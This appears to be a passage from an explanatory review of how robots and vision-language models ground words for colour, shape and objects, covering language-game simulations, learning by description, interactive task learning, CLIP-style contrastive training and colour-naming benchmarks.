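Harnad (2005), in *Language and the game of life*, thought the guessing game was a poor model of language. He argued that our ancestors could point to show each other which of several visible objects they meant, so they did not need words for this. They did need to know what to do with different kinds of things, such as which mushrooms to eat, and they learned this from the consequences of getting it wrong. In his view, language evolved because it offered a faster way to acquire categories. Someone who knows the right words can describe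 a poisonous mushroom to you, and you can then recognise it without having been ill. Similarly, someone who already knows horses and stripes can recognise Harnad's zebra from the description "a horse with stripes". An agent that has only single names for single colours can't learn or teach categories by description.

Harnad also objected that the game tests discrimination, not identification. Telling the topic from three other chips is a relative judgement, whereas calling something "red" also requires telling it from things that are not present. He also thought colour was a poor example of a category, because it has few dimensions and a large innate component, and because people can hardly ever replace a colour word with a description.

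Steels and Belpaeme replied that they were trying to explain only how perceptual categories could become shared, not how language evolved. They defended the game using Harnad's mushroom example. A person who says "don't eat the yellow ones" is picking out some of the objects in view, and words have an advantage over pointing because others may misread a gesture or be looking from a different angle. Steels and Belpaeme also denied that any category is absolute. If all the mushrooms are yellow, "yellow" doesn't distinguish them and the speaker needs another category.

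On the narrower point, the simulation is better than Harnad allows. Each game is a relative judgement, but over thousands of random contexts an agent has to tell a colour from nearly everything in its world that is not close to it. His point about descriptions still holds, and the reply mostly concedes it by limiting its aims. Harnad also accepted that experience and feedback underdetermine categories, which leaves "plenty of room" for differences between agents that speak different languages. The two sides therefore largely agree that two well-functioning learners can mean different things by a word.

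### People do not all see the same colours

All the agents share one model of vision, based on an average human observer. Jameson, in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, pointed out that this choice determines a lot in advance, including which mixtures of light look identical. Agents with the eyes of a honeybee would have produced quite different categories. Vision also varies within human groups. Dichromats, who have only two types of colour receptor, cannot tell some reds from some greens, but they still learn to use "red" and "green" in conversation with everyone else. Jameson expected such differences to affect how well and how fast a population settles on common categories.

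Steels and Belpaeme's student Joris Bleys tested this. In five populations of 20 agents, every agent had its own random variation in colour perception, with a standard deviation of 10 on each coordinate. Five other populations had identical vision. Communicative success rose in the same way in both. The categories did not become equally similar, however: the average distance was 6.45 in the mixed populations and 3.18 in the uniform ones. (Even 3.18 is several times the figures in the table, and the reply gives no explanation, so only the comparison between the two is useful.)

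Agents communicated just as well with categories that were twice as far apart. Several critics had asked Steels and Belpaeme what they meant by categories being "sufficiently shared", and they replied that the categories need to be coordinated well enough for communication to succeed, not identical. The test does not quite resolve Jameson's objection, though. A dichromat is missing a whole dimension of colour, which is a more serious difference than a random shift and may make some games impossible to win by colour alone.

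Wachtler used dichromats to argue against any strong influence of language. Many people with deficient colour vision don't know it until somebody tests them, which suggests to Wachtler that everyday talk rarely depends on exact colours and is too weak to reshape perception. Steels and Belpaeme took the same fact as support for their own view, since people with different categories still coordinate well enough. Both readings seem possible, because the fact shows that conversation tolerates mismatched categories but not whether conversation has changed them.

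In another commentary, Webster and Kay raised a more awkward objection. They compared the simulations with the World Color Survey, which recorded how about 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages name colours. The simulations predict close agreement within a language and large differences between languages. In the survey, however, speakers of the same language choose quite different chips as the best example of a colour, while the averages for different languages lie close together. Other studies have found that the wavelength people pick as a pure green varies by more than 80 nanometres within one language group, so one person's pure green may be another's pure yellow or blue.

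Language makes some difference in this data. For red, green, blue and yellow, the average best examples varied in hue between languages about two to three times as much as they would have if speakers had been assigned to languages at random. But Webster and Kay concluded that a common language is only a weak constraint.

Steels and Belpaeme accepted the findings and added that their own guessing games with people had shown similar variation. They narrowed their claim from whole languages to groups that talk to each other a lot, such as a family, a school class or a team of architects. They predicted that colour categories would converge in these groups, but acknowledged that there was almost no data on this. The narrower claim is reasonable, but it leaves the simulations as evidence that naming can make colour categories converge, not that it usually does so in people. This matters less for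 robots, because a designer can decide how strongly a robot adjusts its categories after each conversation.

### Fast learners and slow children

Vogt and Smith objected that the guessing game is too quick and too helpful to be realistic. Children seem to get little correction when they learn words. Steels and Belpaeme had called feedback from success in communication necessary, but Vogt and Smith's cross-situational learners built a common vocabulary without it, although much more slowly and with considerable difficulty. Vogt and Smith also denied that the game resembles the anthropologists' naming tests, in which the informant learns nothing and nobody negotiates what a word should mean.

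Steels and Belpaeme answered that the feedback in their game is practical, not instruction in language. A mother who asks for a cookie and gets a doll will do something about it, even if she never corrects the child's words. They also doubted that slow learning is an advantage, because robots make many mistakes in seeing and hearing, and a common vocabulary may never get started if learning is too slow. In experiments Steels had carried out with Frédéric Kaplan on real robots, learning by observation alone produced categories, but they were not similar enough for the robots to communicate.

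How much useful feedback children get is a question for child psychologists, but someone teaching a robot can simply provide it. The two sides largely agree on its value, since Vogt and Smith's own unpublished simulations had also suggested that feedback brings learners' categories closer together.

### From simulated chips to real objects

Colour chips are already separated from one another and differ only in colour. In the Talking Heads experiment, Steels and Kaplan let up to 3,000 agents play guessing games about objects that also differed in size, shape, brightness and position. Two agents could use the same word for different properties without noticing. In one case, "babodo" meant the rightmost object to one agent and a bluish green to another. They communicated successfully until the rightmost object was some other colour. The Michigan arm avoids this problem by asking its teacher,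 but these agents had no words for such a question, so they had to wait for a scene in which the two meanings picked out different objects.

Finding the objects was also harder. Two robots running identical software often detected different boundaries for the same object because the light or viewing angle differed slightly. *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (2020) describes a similar difficulty with the Naming Game, in which agents agree on names for individual objects. Researchers needed more robust and finer-grained models when they moved the game from simulation to the real world.

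Steels and Kaplan also tried a one-sided version of the game with a person and a single robot, Sony's dog-shaped AIBO. A human teacher, whom they called a mediator, showed AIBO three objects (a red ball, a yellow puppet called Smiley and a small toy robot called Poo-Chi), named them, and told it whether its answers were right. AIBO stored views of the objects and compared new views with them. It learned the three names. The person's use of the words never changed, so only the robot adapted, which makes AIBO more like the Michigan arm and George than the simulated agents. Steels later claimed, based on work like this, that the symbol grounding problem had been solved.

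More recent work treats the method as a form of learning by reward. *Re-conceptualising the Language Game Paradigm in the Framework of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) links language games to research on agents that learn together, since the agents reinforce whatever worked in a game and weaken whatever failed. Much of the field now studies neural networks that develop their own signals while cooperating on a task. These signals may not resemble human language, which is a disadvantage if a person has to talk to the agents.

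*Lexical Consensus* (2026) gives its agents artificial labels instead of having them invent words. The agents have to ground these labels through examples and retrieval, and in the version with several agents they also have to reach a consensus. This is closer to the situation of several taught robots in one household, where the owner supplies the word "red" and shows each robot some red things. The robots will have seen different examples, so one may call a cup red that another calls orange.

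## Teaching new words with general statements as well as examples

In Harnad's zebra example, a learner picks up the word from a description instead of examples. A robot that could learn this way would need examples for only some of its words, and its teacher could explain the rest.

Studies of dictionaries suggest that only a few words need to be taught by example. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) uses a toy dictionary in which a tomato is a red fruit, red is a dark colour and a fruit is an eatable thing. Someone who knows only "not", "or", "thing", "dark" and "good" can learn "tomato" by looking up the other words. Someone who knows neither "dark" nor "light" can't learn either from the dictionary, because it defines each as the opposite of the other. For real dictionaries, *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014) puts the smallest set of words that can define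 all the others at about 1 percent of the total. But a definition isn't always enough to recognise the thing. The toy dictionary also defines an apple as a red fruit, so a reader who relied on it could not tell apples from tomatoes.

### Toil and theft

Cangelosi and Harnad's *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil* compares two ways of learning a category, using simulations first presented in 1998. "Toil" is trial and error with correction. "Theft" is learning from what somebody else says, and the name is a joke, since the victim loses nothing.

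Their learners are foragers on a grid of 400 squares with 40 mushrooms. A forager should eat mushrooms with black spots and mark the location of those with a dark stalk. If a mushroom has both features, the forager should eat it, mark its location and return there later. Three other features are irrelevant. Each forager is a small neural network that takes in a mushroom's features and produces a movement, an action and a call naming the action, such as EAT. The program corrects the actions and calls during the forager's life. After each generation, the best 20 of 100 foragers have five offspring each. The offspring inherit their parent's starting weights with random changes, but nothing the parent learned.

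All the foragers learned to eat and mark by toil. Some, the toilers, then learned to return by toil as well, from the mushrooms' features, while the others, the thieves, learned it from calls alone. The best thieves returned correctly to 54.7 mushrooms on average, and the best toilers to 44.1. When Cangelosi and Harnad ran a further test starting with 50 thieves and 50 toilers, only thieves were left within ten generations.

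The thieves had an easier problem because the calls EAT and MARK already corresponded to only the two features that mattered, while the toilers had to discover those two among five. Every mushroom of a given kind also came with the same call, and the program still corrected the thieves while they learned. The result therefore shows the advantage of a good description from a reliable speaker, but not how much learners would lose if the speaker were unreliable.

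### Why the first words need examples

Theft, or learning a word from a description, only works if the learner already understands the words in the description. A learner whose words all came from descriptions would be like someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Harnad repeated this condition in *Language Writ Large* (2024) and added that features are themselves categories, so a learner can acquire their names from direct experience or from descriptions, as long as the chain of descriptions starts with words learned from direct experience.

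Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad, in *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft*, tested whether ten small neural networks could learn new words from other words alone. The networks first learned to name pictures of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles. They then received words without pictures, with "circle" and "square" always paired with "symmetric", and "ellipse" and "rectangle" with "asymmetric". When the networks were shown the pictures again, they applied the new words correctly 92 percent of the time, although they had never seen a picture together with either word. This works because the picture of a circle and the word "circle" activate a common pattern inside the network, so linking the word to "symmetric" also links the picture to it. Control networks that had not learned to name the pictures scored 63 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

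In a second version, the networks learned "horse", "turtle", "stripes" and "spots" from pictures, and were then given verbal definitions of "zebra" and of an invented spotted animal, the "sportoise". Cangelosi and colleagues report 83 percent correct against 7 percent for the controls, but their figures for the individual control networks average about 36 percent. Six of the ten controls named the zebra correctly more than half the time, although only one could name the sportoise. The gap is smaller than reported but still large enough to support the claim that descriptions work only if their words are grounded.

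### Storing what is a dumper and what is not

Researchers in Edinburgh have built agents that learn from examples and descriptions in the same conversation. Most learning systems start with a complete list of the concepts they will need and only have to learn what each one looks like. Edinburgh Robotics' *Exploiting Generics During Interactive Task Learning* explains that this list often turns out to be incomplete once a system is in use. For example, a robot in a workshop will come across parts whose names it has never heard.

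*Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes the latest version, which builds toy trucks in a simulator. DINOv2, a visual network pretrained on images and not trained further, turns each part in the camera picture into a long list of numbers. This list replaces the colour averages and outline measurements that designers chose for the Michigan arm.

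For every part name, the agent stores two sets of these lists. One set comes from objects that the teacher has called a dumper, for example, and the other from objects that the teacher has said are not dumpers. From the two sets it builds a support vector machine, a classifier that gives a new part *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ · exp(−γ*d*ᵢ²) + *b*

where the exponential is the Michigan arm's distance-weighted vote with γ in place of 1/2σ², and *b* is a constant. The weight *a*ᵢ is positive for positive examples and negative for negative ones. A training procedure chooses the weights and gives zero weight to examples far from the border, so the examples that are hard to tell apart decide where the border runs.

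The agent builds a new classifier for a word whenever the word's positive or negative examples change. If it mistakes one type of cabin, the "hemtt", for another, the "quad", the teacher says "This is not a quad cabin. This is a hemtt cabin", which adds a negative example for "quad" and a positive one for "hemtt". The negative example helps because each word has its own yes/no classifier, as in Yu, Eshghi and Lemon's agent, so learning "hemtt" doesn't by itself rule out "quad". George also learns from a "no", but it reduces its curve to zero at the rejected example. Here a mistaken "no" is only one stored example, which later examples nearby can outweigh.

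All part and colour words use the same kind of visual list, so the agent doesn't have to ask whether a new word names a colour or a shape, but the examples have to make this clear. If every quad cabin the agent had seen were red, its classifier might partly rely on redness to recognise one.

### How one sentence changes a guess

A generic statement, such as "dump trucks have a dumper", is about a kind and not a particular object. The group first studied such statements in *Interactive Acquisition of Fine-grained Visual Concepts by Exploiting Semantics of Generic Characterizations* (2023), where a simulated restaurant robot has to distinguish wine and spirit glasses that look very similar.

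In one of their examples, the robot sees a glass and gives "brandy glass" a probability of 0.61 and "burgundy glass" 0.62. It is 90 percent sure that the stem is short, and its teacher has said that brandy glasses have short stems. The robot relies on this rule to a degree of 0.95. To combine the evidence, it turns each probability into odds by dividing it by its complement, which gives 1.56 for brandy, 9 for the short stem and 19 for the rule. The score of each possible combination is the product of the odds of whatever holds in it, divided by 19 if the combination breaks the rule:

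| Possible combination | Score | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brandy glass, short stem | 1.56 × 9 = 14.1 | 90% |
| Brandy glass, no short stem | 1.56 ÷ 19 = 0.08 | 0.5% |
| Not a brandy glass, short stem | 9 ÷ 19 = 0.47 | 3% |
| Not a brandy glass, no short stem | 1 | 6% |

The two rows for brandy glasses add up to 0.91, so the rule has raised the probability of a brandy glass from 0.61. If the stem had looked long (a probability of 0.10 that it is short), the same calculation would have given 0.20. The robot applies the rule in both directions, so it also lowers the probability that an object with a short stem is anything other than a brandy glass. That is reasonable only until someone teaches it another kind of glass with a short stem.

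The probability of "burgundy glass" stays at 0.62 throughout, because the sentence doesn't mention burgundy glasses. A person who asked how brandy and burgundy glasses differ, and was told that brandy glasses have short stems, would also infer that burgundy glasses don't. When the robot has this negative rule, its probability for "burgundy glass" falls to 0.19.

Park and colleagues measured how much each piece of information helped by teaching several versions of the robot with 40 different sequences of glasses. The scores are mean average precision, which is 1 when the robot ranks every correct glass above every wrong one.

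| What the robot learns from | Three kinds of glass, after 30 mistakes | Five kinds, after 60 mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "No" only | 0.507 | 0.355 |
| "No" and the right name | 0.529 | 0.426 |
| Also general statements, taken literally | 0.750 | 0.582 |
| Also what they imply about the other kind | 0.805 | 0.681 |
| Also the assumption that the two kinds are otherwise alike | 0.811 | 0.681 |

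General statements helped most at the start. After five mistakes on the three-glass task, the robot that took them literally scored 0.719, compared with 0.371 for the robot given corrected names. However, the literal robot mistook brandy glasses for burgundy glasses 91 percent of the time and burgundy glasses for brandy glasses 30 percent of the time, because it had a reason to rule out only the second mistake. With the implied negative rule, these error rates fell to 24 and 19 percent.

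The assumption that the two kinds are otherwise alike added little and can be wrong, so the robot checks rules based on it against the examples it remembers and drops any rule that an example contradicts.

The comparison favours the general statements in one respect, because it leaves out the effort of teaching the words they rely on. Before the lessons started, the robot could already recognise stems and bowls with 98 percent accuracy, and attributes such as "short" with 86 percent. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a learner who doesn't know what a stem is would have to learn that first.

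### Negative examples that nobody states

A teacher can also rule things out without saying "no". *Processing Embodied Conversation for Interactive Task Learning* (Rubavičius, 2025) describes a related Edinburgh agent that receives instructions such as "move the one red cube in front of a blue cylinder" when it may not know "red" or "cube". "The one red cube" implies that there is exactly one, so once the teacher points to it, the agent can infer that no other object on the table is both red and a cube.

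Matuszek's program treated every object that nobody pointed at as a negative example. That is a fair inference from "the one red cube" but not from "these are yellow", and an agent that interprets words like "the one" and "these" can tell the difference. An agent can also draw inferences from corrections. If it mistakes an object for a cube and picks it up, and the teacher says "No, this is a cylinder", the object becomes a negative example of "cube" although the teacher didn't mention cubes. Rubavičius found that agents that draw these inferences outperform agents that don't.

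### When a rule makes things worse

The 2023 robot recognised parts well from the start. In *Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation*, Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2024) tested an agent that recognised them poorly at first. It had to name types of toy truck that differ in their loads and cabins, while colours, wheels and positions varied at random. They counted its mistakes over each sequence of 120 trucks and averaged the results over 30 sequences.

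In one arrangement, the teacher only corrected the name of the truck. In another, the teacher also gave rules such as "dump trucks have dumpers". In the third, the teacher asked the agent why it had answered wrongly. The agent might point to a part and reply that it had thought this was a dumper. The teacher could then say "This is not a dumper", which gave the agent a negative example of a dumper.

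With four truck types that differed only in their loads, rules reduced mistakes, and asking the agent for its reasons reduced them further. With five types that differed in loads and cabins, an agent that initially recognised parts with only 75 percent accuracy did worse with rules than with corrected names alone. Park and colleagues suspect that the two cabins caused this, because they look alike and come in varying colours. A correct rule about quad cabins doesn't help an agent that keeps mistaking other cabins for them, and may lead it to change a truck name it had right. Correcting the agent's explanations removed this disadvantage. Rules helped again when the agent's initial accuracy was 89 or 98 percent, and at 98 percent the extra benefit of correcting explanations was no longer statistically significant.

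This is a practical version of Cangelosi and Harnad's point about first words, that a description is useless if its words have no grounding. In this experiment, descriptions made of poorly grounded words did harm because the agent treated them as true.

### Building trucks under the teacher's rules

The 2026 agent has to build trucks as well as name them. At the start it has no names for parts or types of truck, and doesn't know how the parts fit together. It can already recognise colours, because Park and colleagues initialised its colour classifiers with a small set of positive and negative examples before the main tasks. During the lessons the agent learns 22 types of part, including cabins, fenders, wheels and loads. Many of them come in five colours.

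When the teacher asks for a dump truck and the agent doesn't know what that is, the teacher can demonstrate how to build one. If the agent already knows the parts, a definition is enough, such as "A dump truck is a truck with a dumper". The agent ties the word to a plan of how the parts join and a list of rules, without learning a separate visual classifier for it, so "dump truck" connects to the camera through "dumper" and "cabin".

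If the agent can't find a part it needs, it asks "Is there a dumper?" and the teacher points to one. If it starts a wrong join, the teacher interrupts and asks what it meant to do. If the reply shows that the agent misidentified a part, the teacher corrects the label. If the agent identified both parts correctly but broke a convention, the teacher states the rule. Some parts are put on the table to provoke this second error, because they fit physically but would make an invalid truck.

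The agent translates each statement into logic that its planner can use. Given "All fenders of fire trucks are red", the planner rejects any plan that includes a fire truck with a fender of another colour. A plan may break the rule "Missile trucks have a green fender" simply because the agent has not found the right fender yet, so the planner subtracts a penalty instead of rejecting the plan. Among the remaining plans, it prefers those whose parts the visual classifiers recognise with the most confidence.

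Demonstrations alone would leave these conventions unclear. If the teacher replaces a yellow chassis piece on a dump truck with a red one, the reason could be that dump trucks must not have yellow parts, that this piece must always be red, or that some rule applies to all trucks.

Park and colleagues compared four versions of the agent on 30 datasets, each with 40 building tasks:

- The agent had no words for parts in common with the teacher and stored past corrections as individual cases.
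- The agent learned part names but no rules.
- The agent learned part names and stored corrections as cases.
- The agent learned part names and the teacher's general statements.

They counted errors over the 40 tasks, including joins that don't fit, parts that break a rule and parts the agent failed to find. The version without part names made by far the most errors. The version that stored corrections as cases did not do reliably better than the one with part names alone. The version that learned general statements made consistently fewer errors than either of these two.

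A rule covers more situations than a case, which explains much of this. A case is something like "when building a dump truck, don't use a blue hemtt cabin if a red quad cabin is available". Both cabins come in five colours, so there are 25 such pairings, and each correction covers one of them. The sentence "a dump truck has a quad cabin" covers all 25. The agent that stored cases didn't try to generalise from them, so the experiment shows that rules work better than a simple memory for corrections. It doesn't show that they would work better than a learner that could work out the rules from several cases, which Park and colleagues leave for future work.

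General statements reduced the agent's errors by giving its planner rules for avoiding parts that would have made an invalid truck. They did not improve its recognition of parts, as all three versions that learned part names recognised parts about equally well throughout. A teacher can therefore change what this agent accepts as a dump truck without changing which parts it accepts as dumpers.

In Cangelosi and Harnad's networks, by contrast, words affected the internal representation of what the networks perceived. Foragers that learned the "return" mushrooms by theft represented them as more distinct from the other kinds than foragers that learned by toil did (for example, a distance of 1.25 from the "eat" mushrooms, against 1.10). The truck-building agent keeps sentences and perception more separate, which makes its rules easy to inspect and use immediately. But in this design, a sentence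 such as "quad cabins are wider than hemtt cabins" would not help it see the difference.

### What the simulator supplied

The results depend on favourable conditions. All three studies by Park and colleagues ran in simulation with a program as the teacher, and compared the agent only with simpler versions of itself. In the 2026 study, the simulator gave the agent perfect outlines and exact positions for every object and carried out its movements without error. A real robot would sometimes outline an object wrongly and then store the faulty image as an example of a word.

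The scripted teacher stated rules that were always correct, in sentences the agent could parse. A mistaken rule could do far more damage than a mistaken label. If a person said that all fenders of a fire truck are green, the planner would reject every correct fire truck until someone removed the rule. People also make general statements that have exceptions. "Birds fly" is true despite penguins, and "dump trucks have a dumper" is still true if one truck has lost its dumper. Park and colleagues noted in 2023 that their robot did not yet handle such exceptions, and the 2026 agent treats each statement as a condition that every truck of that kind must meet.

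Teaching also cannot change the visual network, DINOv2. Each correction only moves a border among the lists of numbers the network produces. If two parts had almost identical lists, more examples would do little to separate them, much as the Michigan arm could not learn "shiny" from average colours. This would happen less often with DINOv2, which captures far more about an object than its average colour. The teacher could still give the agent a rule about which of the two parts to use, but the agent could not reliably tell which one it had picked up.

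## Robots whose words come from models pretrained on captioned images

Park and colleagues' truck-building agent uses a pretrained network to see, but it learns every part name from its teacher. Many newer robots get their words from pretraining too. Their owners can ask for the red mug on the first day without having shown the robot anything red, because its network was trained on a huge number of pictures together with the text people put beside them. What "red" picks out for the robot depends on how those people used the word, so an owner who uses it differently has to overcome what the robot learned from them.

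### Matching pictures with captions

The best-known network of this kind is CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced. Its developers collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained two encoders on them from scratch. The image encoder turns a picture into a long list of numbers, an *embedding*, and the text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. The similarity between a picture's embedding *a* and a caption's embedding *b* is the cosine of the angle between them,

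*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

During training, the program takes a batch of pictures with their captions and has to work out which caption belongs to which picture. For picture *i* the loss is

*L*ᵢ = −ln [ exp(*s*ᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ / τ) ]

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the picture's similarity to caption *j*, and the temperature τ sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. The program also runs the test in the other direction, choosing a picture for each caption, and adjusts both encoders to lower the average loss. Researchers call this objective *contrastive*, because the network learns from the captions that don't belong to a picture as well as from the one that does. Switching to it from an objective that predicted the caption's words made CLIP's training about four times as efficient.

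Suppose a batch contains a red mug, a blue mug and a green plate, and τ is 0.05. The picture of the red mug might compare with the three captions like this (the similarities are made up):

| Caption | Similarity | exp(*s*/τ) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "a red mug" | 0.30 | 403 | 72% |
| "a blue mug" | 0.25 | 148 | 27% |
| "a green plate" | 0.10 | 7 | 1% |

The loss is −ln 0.72, or 0.33. To reduce it, the program raises the similarity to the right caption and lowers the others in proportion to their shares, so it lowers the similarity to "a blue mug" the most. Since the two mugs differ only in colour, the encoders have to distinguish colours. If the batch had contained "a sleeping dog" (similarity 0.05) instead of "a blue mug", the right caption's share would already be 98 percent and the loss 0.02. The network could then pick the right caption just by recognising a mug, and would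 learn almost nothing about "red".

Nobody tells the network that "red" is a colour. Captioned pictures take the place of the teacher who clicked on a block to show it to the Michigan arm, but caption writers mention a colour only when they think it worth mentioning.

### From a similarity score to a movement

The simplest way to use such a network on a robot is to score objects. The vision software cuts each object out of the camera picture, the image encoder turns each cut-out into an embedding, and the text encoder does the same for "a red mug". If a red mug scores 0.31, a blue mug 0.27 and a red bowl 0.26, the robot reaches for the red mug. The same formula and τ give the three objects shares of 55, 25 and 20 percent. The robot can use these shares as a measure of doubt, and could ask a question when the highest shares are close, as George does.

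If somebody has taken the red mug away, the blue mug scores highest, and the robot will bring it unless its designer has set a minimum score. George had an "unknown" model for such cases. With pretrained models, a minimum is hard to choose because a score that is high for one phrase may be ordinary for another.

Current vision-language-action models leave out the separate scoring step. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) describes them as vision-language models adapted to control a robot. The network receives the camera picture and an instruction, which usually identifies an object by its colour, shape or location, and learns to predict the movement. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) distinguishes two ways to produce the movement. The language model can generate it as a string of special tokens, much as it would write text,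 or a separate decoder can turn the network's internal state into continuous motor commands.

Although the robot should inherit "red" from the pretrained network, training for control rewards the right movement whether or not the word contributed to it. *LangForce* (2026) tested this by training a robot model on simulated table-top tasks without any instructions. The model succeeded in 44.6 percent of attempts across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for the same model with instructions. The test scenes resembled the training scenes so closely that the model could work out what to do from the picture alone. Similarly, if there is only one mug on the table, a robot can pick it up without using the instruction. Such success rates are therefore very weak evidence that a robot understands "red".

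A better test keeps the scene the same and changes the words. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) corrupts instructions in six ways and records what happens inside two current robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, as they produce an action. Other work, on language-action alignment, brings back the similarity score by training a model to score how well a robot's view and action fit a description. On a table-top benchmark, the robot's movements were about as good as after ordinary supervised training.

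### Naming colours

Most tests of colour words use vision-language models that answer in text, without a robot. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, repeated Berlin and Kay's naming experiment with six such models. On 111 strongly coloured Munsell chips, where people agree most, the models matched human names 83 to 100 percent of the time. On all 330 chips, they matched computational models of human colour naming only 64 to 83 percent of the time. The vision-language models thus do worst near the borders between colours, which is also where George and the ten people who labelled its images disagreed.

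The researchers then showed each model 957 plain colour samples, 100 times each, and asked "What would you call this color?" All the models shared 21 terms, which made up 67.7 percent of the answers. But GLM4.1V called a wide range of blues simply "blue", while Qwen2.5 divided them into "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue". Qwen2.5 was also much less consistent. GLM4.1V had 24 colour names that it gave to at least one sample all 100 times, while Qwen2.5 had only two. If a robot uses two names for the same cup on different days, its teacher can't easily tell whether it needs correcting.

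*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than colour naming. It gave 32 models, and later OpenAI's GPT-o3, multiple-choice questions on 11 tasks. Three people answered 50 questions per task for comparison. The table lists the percentage of correct answers for GPT-o3, for a model small enough to be realistic for use in a robot, and for the people.

| Task | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | GPT-o3 | People |
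| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name an object's colour, or spot which colours are present | 72.4 | 84.2 | 92.0 |
| Find the object that has a given colour | 74.0 | 92.2 | 90.1 |
| Compare colours, e.g. which object is darker | 48.5 | 82.2 | 79.8 |
| Count the colours in a picture | 22.6 | 46.1 | 62.0 |
| Count the objects of a given colour | 25.2 | 45.6 | 81.3 |
| Read a number hidden in coloured dots | 24.2 | 63.1 | 94.0 |

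With so few people tested, gaps of two or three points mean nothing, so GPT-o3 did as well as they did at finding and comparing colours. It was far behind at counting the objects of one colour, which a robot has to do whenever someone asks for all the red blocks. GPT-o3 dates from April 2025 and much stronger models have followed, so the largest models can now do at least this well. The small model did about as well as guessing on the last three tasks.

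Liang and colleagues also checked whether irrelevant colour changes mislead models. They took questions that had nothing to do with colour and recoloured each picture in nine ways. GPT-4o answered all ten versions correctly for only 46.2 percent of the pictures, while the 78-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 did so for 86.2 percent.

### Size and shape

The scoring method works poorly for the word "large". If the software enlarges every cut-out to the same number of pixels, the image encoder receives nearly the same input for a large red block and a small one. A robot with a depth camera can instead measure the blocks, as the Michigan arm did, and use the network only for "red" and "block".

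A model that receives the whole picture can at least compare the blocks. In ColorBench's closest test of this, the model estimates how much of a picture a colour covers. GPT-o3 scored 71.6 percent and the human participants 59.6 percent, possibly because GPT-o3 could use image-analysis tools. But estimating an area is easier than judging whether a mug is large for a mug.

The Michigan arm needed about 13 examples for each shape word. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models already do well without any examples on simple versions of its tasks, which use abstract figures. They have more difficulty when a familiar object has an unfamiliar shape. One test picture shows a stop sign redrawn as a diamond. A model can look at the outline, or it can recognise a stop sign and answer from memory that it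 is an octagon.

### Which colour belongs to which object

To follow "pick up the red cube", a robot must find a single object that is both red and a cube. A table with a blue cube and a red ball has something red and a cube, but no red cube. Researchers call the ability to keep track of which features go together *binding*.

A network that compresses a picture into one list of numbers has difficulty recording which colour goes with which shape, and simple arithmetic shows why. Let red be +1 and blue −1, and let cube be +1 and sphere −1. If the network only adds these values, a red cube with a blue sphere gives 0, and so does a blue cube with a red sphere. If it multiplies colour by shape for each object before adding, the first scene gives 1 + 1 = 2 and the second gives −1 − 1 = −2.

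Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that CLIP's embedding of a scene with two objects is close to the sum of two object embeddings. They could subtract one object's embedding, add another's, and get a good match for the altered scene. The image embeddings therefore do distinguish a red cube from a blue one. But CLIP has no simple rule for building an object's embedding from its colour and shape. The mapping differs from one combination to the next, as if the encoder had memorised them separately. For combinations they have not memorised, the image and text encoders produce embeddings that don't match, so the similarity score goes wrong.

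The contrastive loss does little to teach CLIP which colour belongs to which object, because a batch rarely contains two captions that differ only in that respect. When Uselis and colleagues trained their own models from scratch on artificial scenes, the models learned to bind colours and shapes in new combinations if their training had covered enough of the possible combinations. These models combined colour and shape by multiplication. CLIP's weakness therefore comes from what it learned, not from comparing two embeddings.

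A vision-language model has more information to use, because its language part can process many pieces of the picture separately. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that such models bind features to objects by keeping an index of where each object is, regardless of what it looks like, and that their binding errors come from failures of this index. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports that models bind features markedly worse than human brains do, especially when objects are cluttered or share features. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026), a model searching for a green T among green Ls and red Ts attends mainly to the letters that share one feature with the target.

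If a robot describes a blue cup as red, an accuracy score does not show whether it misjudged the colour or took it from the cup next door. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates the two errors by using pictures with several objects of one kind. Models must give the colour at a position or the position of a colour, and an error counts as misbinding only if the answer would have been right for a neighbouring object. The distinction matters to a teacher because more examples of red will not help a robot that is taking the colour from the wrong cup.

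### What the captions decide

*Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) uses a board game to directly compare pretrained networks' colour associations with people's. In the study, 325 people picked the best match for words such as "banana" from the game's 480 colours. 162 CLIP-type networks did the same by choosing the colour patch whose embedding was most similar to the word's.

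For many concrete things, including "banana", "pumpkin" and "pig", the networks' most common choice fell in the same colour region as people's. Other choices were odd. The networks most often chose green for "wheat" and pink for "ruby", where people chose orange and red. They chose the same blue patch for "apple", "toad" and "rage", and many also tended towards it for nonsense words and random strings. That patch is near the middle of the board, where the colours are presumably palest, so networks may default to it when a word matches no colour well. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues suspect that the training pictures included too much sky, water and blue web pages. The test is also a little unfair, because captions hardly ever describe a plain patch of colour as an apple, and a robot looking for an apple would compare the word with pictures of fruit.

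Networks trained on carefully filtered or proprietary collections came closer to people than networks trained on unfiltered web data, and the size of an unfiltered collection did not make up for the difference. The researchers compared existing networks, whose designs also differed, so they could not completely isolate the effect of the data.

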